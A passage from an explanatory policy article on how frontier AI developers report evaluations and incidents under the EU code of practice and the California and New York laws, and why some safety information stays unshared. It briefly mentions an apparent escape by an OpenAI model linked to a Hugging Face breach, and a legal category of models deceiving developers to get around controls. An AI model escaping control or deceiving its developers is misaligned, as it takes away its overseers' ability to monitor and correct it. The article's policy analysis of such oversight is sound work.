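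Signatories with the most powerful models must elicit those models' capabilities to at least a state-of-the-art standard. The code lists methods such as more computing at test time, scaffolding, tools, prompts and fine-tuning, and signatories' efforts must match what a realistic attacker could do. The Forum's report offers the same idea as advice. Signatories must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that explains how they ran the evaluations and elicited its capabilities, and includes samples of its inputs and outputs.

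Most of this detail stays with the AI Office. Developers have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so outside researchers and other developers may see very little of the detail. The reports are tied to putting a model on the market, so there may be no report for a model that a company keeps for its own use.

Under the code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents, a signatory also has five days to send a first report after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach linked to its model. The 2026 incidents might count, depending on how serious a breach must be, but it isn't publicly known whether any of the companies reported one to the AI Office.

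#### Duties in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require them to disclose token budgets, numbers of attempts or how they elicited the model's capabilities. Companies can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger public safety, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as those concerns permit.

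Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, plus cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google probably fall outside it, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the models weren't deceiving their developers, but OpenAI's escape is harder to classify.

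New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Lawsuits may reveal more than these reports do because they can force a company to hand over documents that no summary would include, although only after something has gone wrong. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations, and it isn't clear how many of the incidents were already public.

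### The case for leaving some of it unshared

Some of this information should stay with a small group. Anthropic argues in its October update that some safety information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Examples include a working method for getting a model to help with a pathogen and the questions in a private test.

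Incident reports can also harm the victims. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript from its incidents but held back the others, because a full transcript would show strangers how to get into the affected organisations' systems. Early reports may also be wrong. Anthropic corrected a detail in its post within four days.

Sharing more can make important information harder to find. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum warned of channels that fill up with information nobody can act on. If every member sent the others each failed elicitation run, staff would spend their time reading about bugs in other members' software.

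Companies also have a reason not to adopt each other's methods too closely, because if they all test in the same way, they will all miss the same things. Suppose two elicitation methods each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If a government and a developer use different methods whose errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent if they use the same method. Three companies' reliance on Irregular's environments showed how a fault in a shared method can affect everyone who uses it.

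That argument supports keeping several methods in use, but the companies could do this and still tell each other what they had tried. Withholding test budgets is the hardest to defend. Anthropic includes compute in its commercially sensitive information, but the number of tokens a model may use on a practice network reveals far less about a business than the cost of training the model does.
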